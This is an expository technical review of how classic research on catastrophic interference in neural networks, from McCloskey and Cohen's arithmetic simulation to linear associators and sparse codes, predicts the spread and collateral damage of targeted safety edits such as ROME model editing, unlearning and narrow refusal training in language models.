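# What research on interference in neural networks predicts about the spread of targeted safety edits

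## Shared weights, interference and targeted edits

Interference occurs when a change made to a neural network for one item disturbs other items it has stored. This happens because a network stores everything it has learned in one set of numbers, its weights, and most weights are used for many items. Psychologists and computer scientists have studied interference since the 1980s, at first in connectionist networks, which were small simulated networks they built as models of human memory.

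The same effect now matters for the safety of large language models, the much bigger networks behind chatbots. Developers often want to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model, correct a single fact or alter a single behaviour. A safety edit is a change to the model's weights made for one of these purposes. Its target set is the items it should change, and retained material is everything it should leave alone. Spread is any change outside the target set, wanted or unwanted. Unwanted spread that worsens performance on retained material is collateral damage.

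Research on interference gives reasons to expect targeted safety edits to spread in particular patterns. But the early researchers wrote about memory and did not consider safety edits. Some of the predictions below are claims they made about small networks, which may or may not hold for language models, and others go beyond what they claimed.

### How one set of weights holds many things

A neural network consists of computing units and the connections between them. Each unit takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each by the weight of its connection, adds up the results and uses the sum to compute a new number, called its activation, which it passes on. Some units receive the network's input and others produce its output. The units between them are called hidden units, and their activations are the network's intermediate results.

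During training, a program feeds the network an example, compares the output with the right answer and shifts each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Backpropagation is the standard procedure for calculating these shifts. After many rounds over many examples, the errors become small. The network keeps only the weights, not a separate list of the examples.

*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) describes two ways a network can hold an item such as "chimpanzee". In a local representation, one unit stands only for chimpanzees. In a distributed representation, a pattern of activity over many units stands for chimpanzees, and each of those units also takes part in the patterns for other things. The weights let the network re-create a pattern that is not currently active, but until then the pattern exists nowhere in the network. Because each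 weight helps to store many patterns, no single memory has a location that can be pointed to, and a developer cannot remove an item the way one would delete a file.

Suppose the network now learns that chimpanzees like onions. Training changes the weights on the connections from the units active for chimpanzees. The pattern for gorillas uses many of the same units, so the network's output shifts towards gorillas liking onions too, although no example mentioned gorillas. Under a local representation, the gorilla unit would have stayed the same. Hinton and colleagues counted this automatic generalisation among the main virtues of distributed representations, but they also noted that the same effect is harmful when the task is to remember a set of unrelated items accurately. It is then called interference. In the onion example, the shift is useful generalisation if gorillas do like onions, and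 interference if they don't.

How strongly two items interfere depends on their overlap, the extent to which they use the same units, directions or weights. Patterns with no overlap do not interfere, but they do not support generalisation either.

The chapter extends the ape example by supposing that one part of the chimpanzee pattern is common to all apes and another part is unique to chimpanzees. The fact that chimpanzees like onions doesn't indicate how widely that liking holds, so training ties it to both parts. If the network later learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, the corrections remove the tie to the common part and leave the tie to the part unique to chimpanzees. The network learns how widely the fact applies only from examples of animals to which it doesn't apply, and an edit trained on its target set alone leaves those examples out.

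*Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* points out that in many early demonstrations the experimenter chose the patterns by hand and gave similar concepts similar patterns. Language models form their own patterns during training, so their developers have to measure or guess which items lie close to a given target.

Hinton and colleagues did not expect interference to be severe. They reasoned that storing an item takes very small changes to a very large number of weights. For that item the changes all add up, but for an unrelated item some help and some hinder, so they mostly cancel out. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024), in their review *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, describe this expectation as a hypothesis that later simulations proved wrong. However, the original argument applied only to unrelated items, and the best-known simulation against it used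 closely related ones.

### The arithmetic simulation of 1989

In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add, in roughly the order a child might learn. They trained it on the 17 single-digit sums that involve a one, from 1+1 to 9+1 and from 1+2 to 1+9, until it had learned them all thoroughly. Then they trained it only on the 17 sums that involve a two, while continuing to test it on the earlier sums.

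Within one to five trials on the twos, accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 20%. Five trials later it was 1%, and by trial 15 the network got none of the ones right. Accuracy fell sharply in the first trials even on 1+2 and 2+1, which the network was still practising because they appear in both sets.

McCloskey and Cohen varied the number of hidden units and the size of the weight changes, trained longer on the first set, and froze some of the weights, but none of these remedies helped enough. Roger Ratcliff independently reported similar losses in 1990 in networks of several sizes. These studies counted an answer as correct only if every output unit came within 0.5 of its target value, so a network could score zero and still retain a good deal of information.

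Interference is milder in people. In 1959 the psychologists Barnes and Underwood had volunteers learn a list that paired nonsense syllables with adjectives (such as "dax" with "regal"), then a second list that paired the same syllables with different adjectives. Recall of the first list declined gradually, and when the volunteers had learned the second list about as well as they were going to, they could still recall more than half of the first. McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a version of this task, with an additional input to indicate which list was being tested. The network lost practically all of the first list before it produced a single correct answer from the second. McCloskey and Cohen called the interference "catastrophic" because of this difference between people and networks.

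The network had enough capacity for both lists. When McCloskey and Cohen alternated old and new items during training (interleaved training), it learned every pair without trouble. Van de Ven and colleagues draw the general lesson that if the same network learns two tasks in alternation but forgets one when trained on them in sequence, lack of capacity cannot be the cause. A set of weights that works for both lists exists, but training on the second list alone does not steer the network towards it.

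### Edits as a second lesson

Model editing, one form of targeted edit in use today, rewrites a chosen fact or association in the weights without retraining the whole model. For example, GPT-2 XL, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, completes the words "Elon Musk was born in" with "South Africa". In *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) altered weights in one of its layers, and it then answered "Germany". A false answer is useful for research because it can't be mistaken for something the model had already learned.

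Unlearning is training meant to remove chosen knowledge or abilities from a model. For example, a developer might train a model until it can no longer explain how to make a virus spread more easily, while hoping to keep the rest of its knowledge of virology. Researchers call the material targeted for removal the "forget set" and the developer's sample of material to keep the "retain set". Narrow safety training teaches a model one limited behaviour, such as refusing requests to write malicious software, by training it on further examples.

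A good edit has both locality and generality. Locality is the degree to which it leaves retained material unchanged, and generality is the degree to which it also holds for rewordings and consequences of the target. If the Musk edit has good generality, the model should also complete "Musk's native country is" with "Germany" and place his birth in Europe. Good locality means the model should still give South Africa as Nelson Mandela's birthplace.

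The vocabulary in this field is not settled. Benz and colleagues use "specificity" for what this report calls locality, and use "locality" for an edit that touches only a small subset of the weights. The distinction matters because, when weights are shared, an edit to very few of them can still change a great many answers.

The problem in the onion example also makes it hard to achieve both generality and locality. A developer wants the edit to carry over to rewordings but not to neighbouring facts. On the early theory, how far it carries over to either depends on their overlap with the target, and a rewording such as "Musk's native country" is not guaranteed to overlap more with the edited sentence than a neighbouring fact such as "Mandela was born in" does.

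An edit to a trained model can be seen as a small case of sequential learning, with the original training corresponding to the ones sums and the edit to the twos. During the edit, the model practises only the target set unless the developer adds some of the retained material. Van de Ven and colleagues name correcting errors and biases in trained networks as one use of continual learning, the study of how networks can keep learning without losing what they had, and add that such corrections are difficult. Some model-editing methods, including the one in the Musk example, calculate the new weights from a formula instead of training towards them, but the weights they change are also used for other facts.

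In unlearning, the developer intends the model to lose the target material, so the forgotten ones sums correspond instead to the ordinary virology that the developer hoped to keep.

Language models differ from the networks of 1989 in at least two ways that could change the outcome. One is scale. The psychologist Robert French (1991), in *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, experimented on a network with three layers of eight units, which makes 128 connections. GPT-2 XL has about 1.5 billion weights and is small by current standards. Early results give little support to the idea that larger networks suffer less interference because they have more room to keep their patterns apart. Neither McCloskey and Cohen nor Ratcliff eliminated the problem by adding hidden units, and van de Ven and colleagues cite work from 2013 that found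 it again in the deep networks of that time. But all of those networks were much smaller than current language models, which also store far more information that could be disturbed.

The other difference is the amount of earlier training. McCloskey and Cohen's network had learned only 17 sums when the second lesson began, whereas a language model has been trained on an enormous quantity of text before anyone edits it. Repetition alone seems to give no protection. French wrote that a network trained 1,000 times on an association forgets it just as quickly as one trained 100 times. Broad earlier training may protect a network, however. French's *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*, a summary of a 1993 workshop, describes experiments in which Phil Hetherington first trained networks on a large number of items of the same type as those they would later learn in sequence. The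 earlier training led the networks to give new items patterns with less overlap, and interference almost vanished.

This is probably the best reason to doubt that the arithmetic result applies directly to language models, but it is weaker for safety edits than for ordinary new facts. Hetherington's new items resembled what the network had already learned, whereas a targeted edit may contradict what the model has learned, by changing Musk's birthplace to Germany, or remove some of it, such as part of virology.

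### Six forecasts

Put in terms of safety edits, the older work yields these forecasts:

1. Collateral damage grows with the overlap between the target set and the retained material, and with the size of the change.
2. Sparse codes, in which only a few units are active for any one item, or codes that are separated in some other way, confine an edit at some cost to generalisation.
3. Edits that fit existing knowledge disturb less than edits that contradict it.
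4. Damage accumulates over many edits and may rise sharply near a capacity limit.
5. Rehearsal, which is training again on old items while new ones are learned or removed, limits damage, most efficiently with items close to the target.
6. Lost performance overstates lost information, so relearning is quick.

French proposed in 1991 that two representations interfere in direct proportion to their overlap. French also wrote in the workshop summary that forgetting is worst when high overlap is combined with a large output error, which produces large weight changes. McCloskey and Cohen likewise concluded that more new learning brings more disruption.

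French also argued that separating the codes protects old items but reduces generalisation somewhat, and he thought this trade-off was inevitable. But at the 1993 workshop, Stephan Lewandowsky presented simulations in which some ways of separating the codes reduced interference and left generalisation intact, while others impaired generalisation.

Hetherington's experiments support one part of the forecast about existing knowledge, that relevant prior knowledge protects a network when new items fit in with it. The other part, that new items do more harm when they contradict prior knowledge, is an inference from those experiments and from French's remark about large errors.

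The old evidence for a capacity limit comes from Sparse Distributed Memory, a different kind of memory from an ordinary neural network. French described it as storing new items with little interference until it holds somewhat under 100,000 of them. As it fills up, new items begin to damage old ones and are not stored properly themselves. Applying this to a series of edits is an extrapolation, because an edit usually replaces something instead of adding to what is stored, and because nobody knows the capacity limit of a language model. French also warned that a single new item can wipe out everything an ordinary network has stored, even when the network is nowhere near capacity.

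The first half of that forecast follows directly from work in the 1990s, when several groups showed that rehearsal reduces forgetting. The second half, that rehearsal works best with items close to the target, extends the argument about the apes. Examples of gibbons and orangutans correct an overbroad lesson about chimpanzees, and examples of unrelated things would correct it much less.

The forecast about relearning is based on savings, which measures how much less training a network needs to relearn something it has apparently forgotten than to learn it for the first time. Researchers measured savings directly in small networks that had forgotten by accident. It is less certain that the result applies to unlearning, because unlearning trains the network directly against what it is meant to forget.

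## The mathematics of how a change to shared weights spreads

In the linear associator, the simplest network that can store associations, the prediction that damage grows with overlap and with the size of the change can be written as an exact equation. *A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory* (Anderson, 1972) presented the network as a model of one group of neurons driving another, and *Correlation Matrix Memories* (Kohonen, 1972) presented it as a device for looking up stored patterns. Some current model-editing methods apply the same equation to a single layer of a language model.

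### The linear associator

A linear associator has input units and output units but no hidden units. Its input is a list of activations called the key, k, and the output it should give for that key is another list called the value, v. The matrix W contains one weight for each pair of input and output units. The output for k is the product Wk.

To store a key-value pair, the network adds to each weight the product of the key and value activations it connects. In matrix notation, it adds each pair's vkᵀ to the same weight matrix W.

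The overlap between two keys is their dot product, written k∗·k, which comes from multiplying the keys entry by entry and adding up the results. For keys of length 1, it is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. When the network stores a new pair with key k∗ and value v∗, the output for any other key k changes by

v∗ × (k∗·k).

If the keys for chimpanzees and gorillas have length 1 and a dot product of 0.8, then storing a value for chimpanzees adds 80% of that value to the output for gorillas.

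Kohonen called the unwanted part of an output "crosstalk" and noted that it can reinforce or oppose the stored data. Crosstalk vanishes if all the keys are perpendicular to each other, but when keys have d entries, at most d of them can be. Anderson called the network an "interactive memory" because the stored items interact, and treated the contribution of all the other pairs as random noise, whose variance grows in proportion to the number of pairs.

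Even when keys overlap, a better choice of W can offset the crosstalk between the stored pairs and return every stored value exactly. According to Kohonen (1973), this works if no key is a weighted sum of the others, which means there can be no more pairs than entries in a key.

Neither author discussed the consequence for unlearning. In the 1972 memory, the output for gorillas contains 0.8 of the chimpanzee value as crosstalk. Subtracting the chimpanzee pair from W removes that crosstalk, so recall for gorillas improves. In a memory with exact recall, the same subtraction removes the crosstalk but leaves the offset that cancelled it, so the output for gorillas becomes wrong by 0.8 of the chimpanzee value. A trained language model is probably more like the memory with exact recall, because training has corrected many of the errors that crosstalk would cause.

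### The ROME update and its leak

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) applied the linear associator to language models in a method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). These models are transformers, networks that process text in fragments called tokens. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which carries information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one token at a time. The MLP contains two weight matrices with a non-linear step between them, and ROME treats the second as a linear associator.

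For the edit that moves Elon Musk's birthplace to Germany, the key k∗ is the list of activations that enter this matrix at the last token of "Elon Musk", averaged over various preceding texts. A numerical search finds a value v∗ that makes the model answer "Germany". Let r = v∗ − Wk∗, the difference between the output the developer wants and the present one. The developer adds a matrix Δ to W, and the edit succeeds if Δk∗ = r. Many matrices meet this condition. ROME chooses the one that changes the outputs for ordinary text least, as follows:

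1. Let C be the average of kkᵀ over keys from ordinary text. Its entries measure how strongly each part of a key varies and which parts tend to be active together. The average squared change in output over that text is the trace of ΔCΔᵀ, the sum of its diagonal entries.
2. Minimising this quantity under the condition Δk∗ = r, with a vector λ of Lagrange multipliers, gives ΔC = λk∗ᵀ, and therefore Δ = λ(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ.
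3. Substituting this into Δk∗ = r gives λ = r / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗).
4. For any other key k, the output therefore changes by

r × (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗).

The fraction that multiplies r is the leak. If the leak is 1, the other key receives the whole change, and if it is 0, the key receives none. A negative leak pushes the key's output the opposite way. The original derivation minimises the error on stored pairs instead, and gives the same formula if W already fits those pairs as well as it can.

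The effect of C shows up even with keys of two entries. Take k∗ = (1, 0):

| Other key | Leak if C is the identity matrix | Leak if C = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]] |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| (1, 1)/√2 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | −0.80 |

When C is the identity matrix, the two entries vary independently and the leak equals the overlap. In the other case, the entries usually rise and fall together, so most keys from ordinary text lie near the diagonal direction (1, 1). The update gives the second entry a weight of −0.8, which cancels most of the leak onto these keys. Over text with this C, the average squared leak is 0.36, compared with 1 for an update based on the plain dot product.

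The side effects fall on unusual keys. The key (0, 1) is perpendicular to the target, so the plain update would not have affected it, but it now receives 80% of the change in the opposite direction. ROME estimates C from Wikipedia. A safety edit that used this estimate would shield the kinds of text that are common in an encyclopaedia and could expose kinds that are rare there, such as a chatbot's refusals.

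Leaks can also be asymmetrical. With the correlated C, an edit at (1, 0) leaks only 0.14 onto (1, 1)/√2, but an edit at (1, 1)/√2 leaks 0.71 onto (1, 0), the same as without shielding. An edit to something common in ordinary text is therefore harder to confine than an edit to something unusual.

A later method, AlphaEdit, restricts the update to directions that are practically absent from a sample of retained keys. However, *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) found that this protection held for 3,000 edits and weakened after about 5,000.

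### The rule for gradient training

Most unlearning and narrow safety training proceeds by small steps rather than by a formula. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the model is on an item. Its gradient is a list with one entry per weight, giving how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Write g(a) for the gradient on item a and g(b) for the gradient on item b. A training step of size h on item a subtracts h × g(a) from the weights, and the loss on item b changes by about

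−h × g(a)·g(b).

Training on a also helps b if the dot product is positive and harms b if it is negative. Some unlearning methods use gradient ascent, which adds h × g(a) to the weights to raise the loss on the target. This reverses the sign of the effect, so it harms the retained items that ordinary training on the target would have helped.

For a linear associator that minimises squared error, the dot product of the gradients for a and b is the overlap between their errors multiplied by the overlap between their keys. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) derives a similar product for language models. In its example, training a model to place the invented town of Bergadena in Greece also pushes the model's answer for Milan towards Greece, in proportion to the overlap between the keys for the two names. The derivation assumes a small step and keys that stay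 fixed during training.

These first-order estimates ignore terms in h² and beyond, so they can fail badly for exactly the material a developer wants to keep. If the model already answers item b perfectly, g(b) is zero and the estimate predicts no damage. In the linear associator, b's loss actually rises by ½h² times the squared error on a times the squared key overlap. With h = 0.1, an error of length 1 and a key overlap of 0.8, one step adds only 0.003, but training on a until it is fully learned adds 0.32. The loss rises whether the overlap is positive or negative.

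Training a linear layer on one pair to convergence gives the same result as ROME with C set to the identity matrix. Plain gradient training on the target set therefore does not protect ordinary text from the change, unless the developer adds retained material or another constraint.

The estimate also gets worse over many steps, because the gradients change as the weights move. This is a particular problem for gradient ascent, which has no natural stopping point. In a linear associator with keys of length 1 and h = 0.1, each ascent step multiplies the error on the target by 1.1, so 50 steps multiply it by about 117, and the leak onto other keys grows with it. The standard language-model loss limits how hard each step pushes on the outputs, but the push does not weaken as the target answer becomes less likely.

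Many training programs rescale the step for each weight separately, so the weights do not move exactly along the gradient. The dot product of g(b) with the actual change in the weights is then the better first-order estimate.

### Superposition and the build-up of leaks

A language model stores far more features than its layers have dimensions, along directions that are nearly but not exactly perpendicular. This is called superposition. *Knowledge in Superposition* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with a network of three neurons, in which three features can all be perpendicular to each other but six features have to overlap.

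The arrangement is efficient when only a few features are active for any one input, as *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting* (2026) explains, but a change that strengthens one direction can disturb others. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) adds that overlapping features may interfere little with each other if they are rarely active together. This helps in ordinary use, because the crosstalk comes from other features in the same input. It protects less against an edit, which leaks into the output for a retained key whenever that key comes up, even if the edit's target is nowhere in the text.

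A space with many dimensions has many nearly perpendicular directions. The dot product of two random keys of length 1 averages zero and has a typical size of 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. Llama-2 7B, an open language model from Meta, has a width of 4,096, so the typical size is 1/64, or about 0.016. A single edit with that much leak would have little effect on a typical unrelated fact.

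The total leak after many edits depends on how the individual leaks combine. If they have random signs and each edit is about the same size, they partly cancel, and the total after N edits is about √(N/d). For d = 4,096, that is 0.10 after 41 edits and 0.49 after 1,000. If every leak instead pushes a retained output in the same direction, the total is N/√d. For the same d, that is 0.09 after six edits and 0.11 after seven.

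The number of edits a layer can take before the total leak reaches a chosen tolerance grows in proportion to the layer's width d when the leaks have random signs, but only in proportion to √d when they all add up. Quadrupling the width would quadruple the limit in the first case and double it in the second.

*MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) uses a baseline of the same square-root form to judge how crowded the keys in an MLP are. It also measures whether a query partly activates the wrong facts whose values are easiest to confuse with the correct value, in which case the errors compound.

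Leaks from safety edits may add up more than leaks from a random series of factual corrections. Changing one person's birthplace to Germany and another's to Peru pushes the outputs in different directions. Teaching a model to refuse a family of requests pushes every output towards the same refusal, and the keys for those requests probably share a component. A harmless request whose key also contains that component would then receive leaks of the same sign from every example. This is an extrapolation from the algebra, not a measured result.

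### The edit limit in The Deterministic Horizon

Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, presents a theorem that perfect locality and perfect generality are impossible together when a model stores more features than it has dimensions. It goes on to derive a limit on the number of edits:

K∗ = τ√d / (cη(1 − 1/α)).

Here α is the number of stored features divided by d, c/√d is the typical overlap between keys, η is the average size of an edit, and τ is the total disturbance the developer will tolerate. For Llama-2 7B, Guo sets α to 2.1, c to 1.10, η to 0.87 and τ to 0.1, which gives a limit of about 13 edits.

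If the retained keys span the whole space, a single edit cannot change the target's output without also changing the output for at least one retained key. Every possible key, including the target's, is then a weighted sum of the retained keys, so an update that leaves their outputs unchanged also leaves the target's output unchanged. Kohonen's condition for exact recall covers the opposite case.

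However, the unavoidable leak can be very small. For random keys of length 1, the ROME formula implies that the average squared leak onto the other features is at least about (1 − 1/α)/d. With Guo's values, this gives a typical leak of 0.011.

The theorem is also narrower than its name suggests. In the proof, "generalisation" means only that the edit produces the new value for the target's own key, not that it works for rewordings. The theorem therefore establishes a conflict between locality and the success of the edit itself. It does not settle whether an edit can carry over to rewordings without changing neighbouring facts.

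The step from one edit to a limit of 13 edits is much weaker. Guo assumes that successive edits are independent and states that the variance of the total leak grows in proportion to the number of edits, as it does when the leaks have random signs. The typical total then grows with the square root of the number of edits, so the limit should be proportional to d, or about 85 edits with Guo's numbers. A limit proportional to √d requires the leaks to add up in the same direction, which contradicts the independence the proof assumes.

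Guo cites Markov's inequality to get from the variance to the limit, but that inequality only puts an upper bound on the probability that a quantity is large. It cannot show that the damage must become large after a given number of edits.

Even with the algebra corrected, the limit would depend on other simplifications. It assumes that the memory is linear and counts any disturbance above τ as damage, but a model keeps giving the right answer until another answer scores higher. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* therefore predicts less forgetting of facts for which the right answer scores far above its competitors. Guo also uses the width of the signal passed between layers, 4,096, although ROME's keys come from inside the MLP, where Llama-2 7B has 11,008 units.

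Guo's experiments nevertheless fit the √d formula quite well. The observed limits were 5 edits for GPT-2 Small, 6 for GPT-2 Medium, 9 for Pythia-1.4B and 13 for Llama-2 7B. If the limit were proportional to d, Llama-2 7B's limit of 13 would imply a limit of only two or three for GPT-2 Small. ROME's leaks may therefore add up more than they would if their signs were random.

Four models from three families are weak evidence for a scaling law. The tolerance τ also depended on the results, because Guo chose it to match the point at which the loss of trivia facts became measurable. Raising τ from 0.05 to 0.15 raises the predicted limit from 6 to 19 edits. Llama-2 7B lost facts gradually, with no sharp ceiling, retaining 91% of the tested facts after 10 edits with ROME, 84% after 15 and 58% after 50.

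Later methods show that the damage also depends on whether each edit accounts for earlier ones. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves upper bounds on how large the edited weights can become. The bound rises linearly with the number of edits if each edit is calculated without regard to earlier ones, and logarithmically if each update also protects the keys of earlier edits. It stays constant if the series produces the same weights as one joint calculation over all the edits.

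With the joint-equivalent method, the language model Qwen3-8B scored 72.5% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, after 1,000 edits and 70.5% after 10,000. This is hard to reconcile with a general limit of 13 edits. But stable weights and good general scores can coexist with heavy damage to a model's knowledge of other facts. The same model's locality score on CounterFact, a benchmark of deliberately false edits, was only 11.3 after 1,000 edits and 8.8 after 10,000.

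### Measured overlap in language models

The estimates above assume that keys overlap like random directions. Hu and colleagues tested this assumption in 11 models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-2 13B, by calculating the ROME leak between every pair of 128 facts, with C estimated from Wikipedia. In every layer they examined, most leaks were close to zero and the average was zero, but a few were far larger than random directions would produce.

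Facts generally overlapped less in larger models. In the first layer, the twentieth-largest leak was 0.61 in GPT-2 Small, 0.35 in GPT-2 Large and 0.07 in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights. Later layers tended to have more overlap than early ones.

The rare large leaks matter most for a targeted edit, because they determine which other facts change with the target. In GPT-J's first layer, seven pairs of facts had a leak of 1.00 in both directions, and the next-largest leak was 0.13. One of the seven pairs was two wordings of the same fact, that the University of Washington is in Seattle. A leak of 1 is desirable there, since an edit to one wording should also change the other.

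Other overlaps were plainly unwanted. The writers Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky had identical keys, and so did Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1. Hu and colleagues treat such pairs as closely related knowledge, but a simpler explanation is that the names end in the same token. ROME takes its key from the last token, and the first MLP in GPT-J runs in parallel with attention, so it receives no information about the earlier words. Two names with the same final token therefore have the same key at that layer. Editors normally work on later layers, where attention has already brought in the rest of the name, so the figure of 1.00 overstates the problem for a typical edit. The examples still show that overlap inside a model can depend on coincidences of spelling as well as on meaning.

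Hu and colleagues argue that interference accumulates linearly with the number of edits. When they applied ROME repeatedly to GPT-J, the model's confidence in unrelated facts fell until it lost them. But interference grows linearly only if the side effects of successive edits push in the same direction. Their measurements point to slower growth for unrelated facts, because side effects that average zero should partly cancel.

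They also found that the keys are close to perpendicular only after whitening, a transformation that uses C to make them vary equally in every direction. The raw keys in the last layers of Llama-3 8B and Llama-3.1 8B did not tend to be perpendicular. The 1/√d estimate therefore suits ROME, which includes whitening in its formula, better than it suits plain gradient training, which depends on raw overlap.

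Newer measurements confirm that raw overlap can be large. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* compares a model's internal representations of real cities and invented places. The average cosine, which is the dot product after scaling both vectors to length 1, was 0.45 for random identifiers, 0.58 and 0.64 for two mixtures of identifiers and name fragments, and 0.71 for invented names made entirely from pieces of real ones. Random directions in a space of a few thousand dimensions would average zero. When the model learned 10,000 new facts of one type, its accuracy on other facts fell more for types with greater overlap, by 2.1, 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 percentage points in the order listed above.

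However, raw cosine cannot be the whole explanation. In the paper's formula, forgetting depends on the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with the old one. With a cosine of 0.45, a million random identifiers should therefore cause at least twenty times as much interference as 10,000 name-like inventions. But the identifiers caused a loss of at most 4 points, less than half the loss from the names.

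Much of the 0.45 overlap probably comes from a component that nearly all place representations share. Training on many facts with varied answers can correct errors along such a component, because every new example involves it. A narrow safety edit that pushes all its examples towards one answer would lack this correction, so the same raw overlap could do more harm.

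## Small-network simulations of overlap, sparse codes and prior knowledge

In the equations for a linear associator, the overlap between keys is given. A network with hidden units forms its own patterns during training, so a researcher can make those patterns overlap less and check whether the network forgets less. Several researchers did this in the early 1990s, in networks with 80 to about 65,000 connections. Later simulations kept the training method the same and varied how well a new item fitted what the network had already learned.

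### French's overlap measure

French thought catastrophic forgetting was a direct consequence of overlap, so he wanted "semi-distributed" codes that were separate enough to protect old items but still shared enough to generalise.

To calculate French's activation overlap, take the smaller of each hidden unit's two activations, add these up and divide by the number of units. For the patterns (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.0, 1.0, 0.2), this gives

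(0.2 + 0.0 + 0.9 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.3.

The two patterns are almost identical, with a cosine of 0.99, even though the figure looks low. The first pattern's overlap with itself is only 0.325, so the measure depends on how active the units are overall as well as on how similar the patterns are.

French's proposal that interference is directly proportional to overlap can't be exactly right. If two items activate the same single unit in a layer of eight, their overlap is only 0.125, yet any change to that unit's outgoing weights fully affects both items. The measure works better as an average over many items, because patterns with few active units are less likely to share one.

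### Activation sharpening

French then changed the training procedure so that each item would come to rely on a few highly active hidden units:

1. Feed an input forward to the hidden layer and record the activations.
2. Pick the k most active units. Raise each of them from A to A + α(1 − A), and lower every other unit from A to A − αA. With French's α of 0.2, an activation of 0.6 rises to 0.68 if the unit is among the k, and an activation of 0.5 falls to 0.40 if it isn't.
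3. Treat the difference between the old and new activations as an error, and use backpropagation to adjust the weights between the input and the hidden layer.
4. Feed the input forward again, this time all the way to the output, and train on the output error as usual.
5. Repeat.

This reduces interference because backpropagation changes a hidden unit's outgoing weights in proportion to its activation. If a unit is almost inactive for a new item, its outgoing weights hardly change. The new item then mainly disturbs old items that share one of its highly active units.

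French tested the method on a network with eight input, eight hidden and eight output units. The network learned eleven associations and then a new one, after which French tested one of the original eleven. The network's first answer was very poor, with an error above 0.95 on at least one output unit in almost every case. French therefore measured how many training cycles the network needed to relearn the association, averaged over 20 runs. The experiment showed that the method made relearning faster, but it did not show that the method kept recall intact.

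| Units sharpened (k) | Cycles to relearn | Possible patterns | Chance that two patterns share at least one active unit | Chance that they share at least two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 330 | – | – | – |
| 1 | 81 | 8 | 13% | 0% |
| 2 | 53 | 28 | 46% | 4% |
| 3 | 175 | 56 | 82% | 29% |
| 4 | 326 | 70 | 99% | 76% |
| 5 | 346 | 56 | 100% | 100% |

The last three columns assume idealised patterns with exactly k active units, and the percentages assume that the network picks those units at random. French stopped every run at 500 cycles, so the highest averages may be too low.

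The benefit reverses because raising k adds possible patterns but also makes collisions more likely. With one active unit there are only eight patterns for eleven associations, so some associations must share a pattern. With two there are 28, which is enough. French suggested choosing the smallest k that gives more patterns than there are items, which is two for this network. Above that, the network doesn't need the extra patterns, and collisions become more likely. With four of the eight units active, sharpening achieves little, since roughly half the hidden units in an ordinary network are active for any item.

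Murre (1992), in *The Effects of Pattern Presentation on Interference in Backpropagation Networks*, reported that two shared active units can be enough to almost completely erase the earlier of two patterns. This fits French's results well. As k goes from two to four, the chance that two random patterns share at least two active units rises from 4% to 76%, and relearning slows from 53 cycles to 326. The match is only suggestive, because Murre's figure came from an analysis of Ratcliff's networks and sharpened patterns aren't really random.

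Sparse codes make overlap between items rarer, but each overlap causes more interference. If two items have two active units each and share one, their cosine similarity is 0.5. An edit in such a network would change a few facts substantially and leave most alone. Sparseness also doesn't separate an edit from the fact it contradicts, because the input stays the same and only the answer changes. The edit is meant to change that fact, but retained facts that depend on the same few units would also receive much of the change.

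### Sparse Distributed Memory

Pentti Kanerva's Sparse Distributed Memory, published in 1988, uses sparse codes by design. It has a million storage locations, each with a random 1,000-bit address and 1,000 counters. The memory stores a 1,000-bit string at every location whose address differs from the string in at most 450 bits, which is about 1,000 locations, or 0.1% of the total. At each of them, it adds 1 to a counter where the string has a 1 and subtracts 1 where it has a 0. To recall the string, it sums each counter across the same locations and outputs a 1 wherever the sum is positive.

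Two random strings share about one location on average. A stored string adds 1,000 in the right direction to each of its own sums, and the other strings together add random noise. By a rough calculation, the noise is typically about 140 when the memory holds 10,000 strings, and practically every bit is correct. At 100,000 strings the noise is about 450, and roughly one bit in 80 is wrong. This is consistent with French's statement that the memory saturates at somewhat less than 100,000 items.

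The calculation also shows how damage could rise sharply near a capacity limit. The noise grows smoothly from the first item, but errors appear only when it is large enough to reverse the sign of a sum. A series of edits to a language model could behave similarly if each edit slightly reduces how strongly the model favors the right answer over others. A test after the first few edits would then show almost no errors.

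In this memory, an item that contradicts an old one does no more harm to unrelated items than any other new item does, because the storage rule doesn't depend on what the memory already holds. Reversing the additions and subtractions that stored a known string deletes it exactly. A network trained by backpropagation, by contrast, changes its weights in response to errors, and a contradiction produces a large error.

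### Kortge's novelty rule

Kortge (1990), in *Episodic Memory in Connectionist Networks*, changed which part of an input the network learns from, whereas sharpening changes the patterns the network forms. The experiments used networks that learn to reproduce their input, so the difference between input and output shows which parts of the input are unfamiliar. Kortge called this difference the novelty vector.

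Ordinary backpropagation changes each weight by the product of the learning rate, the receiving unit's error signal and the sending unit's activation. Kortge's rule replaces that activation with the sending unit's novelty. For the hidden layer, Kortge fed the novelty vector through the first set of weights and used the resulting activations.

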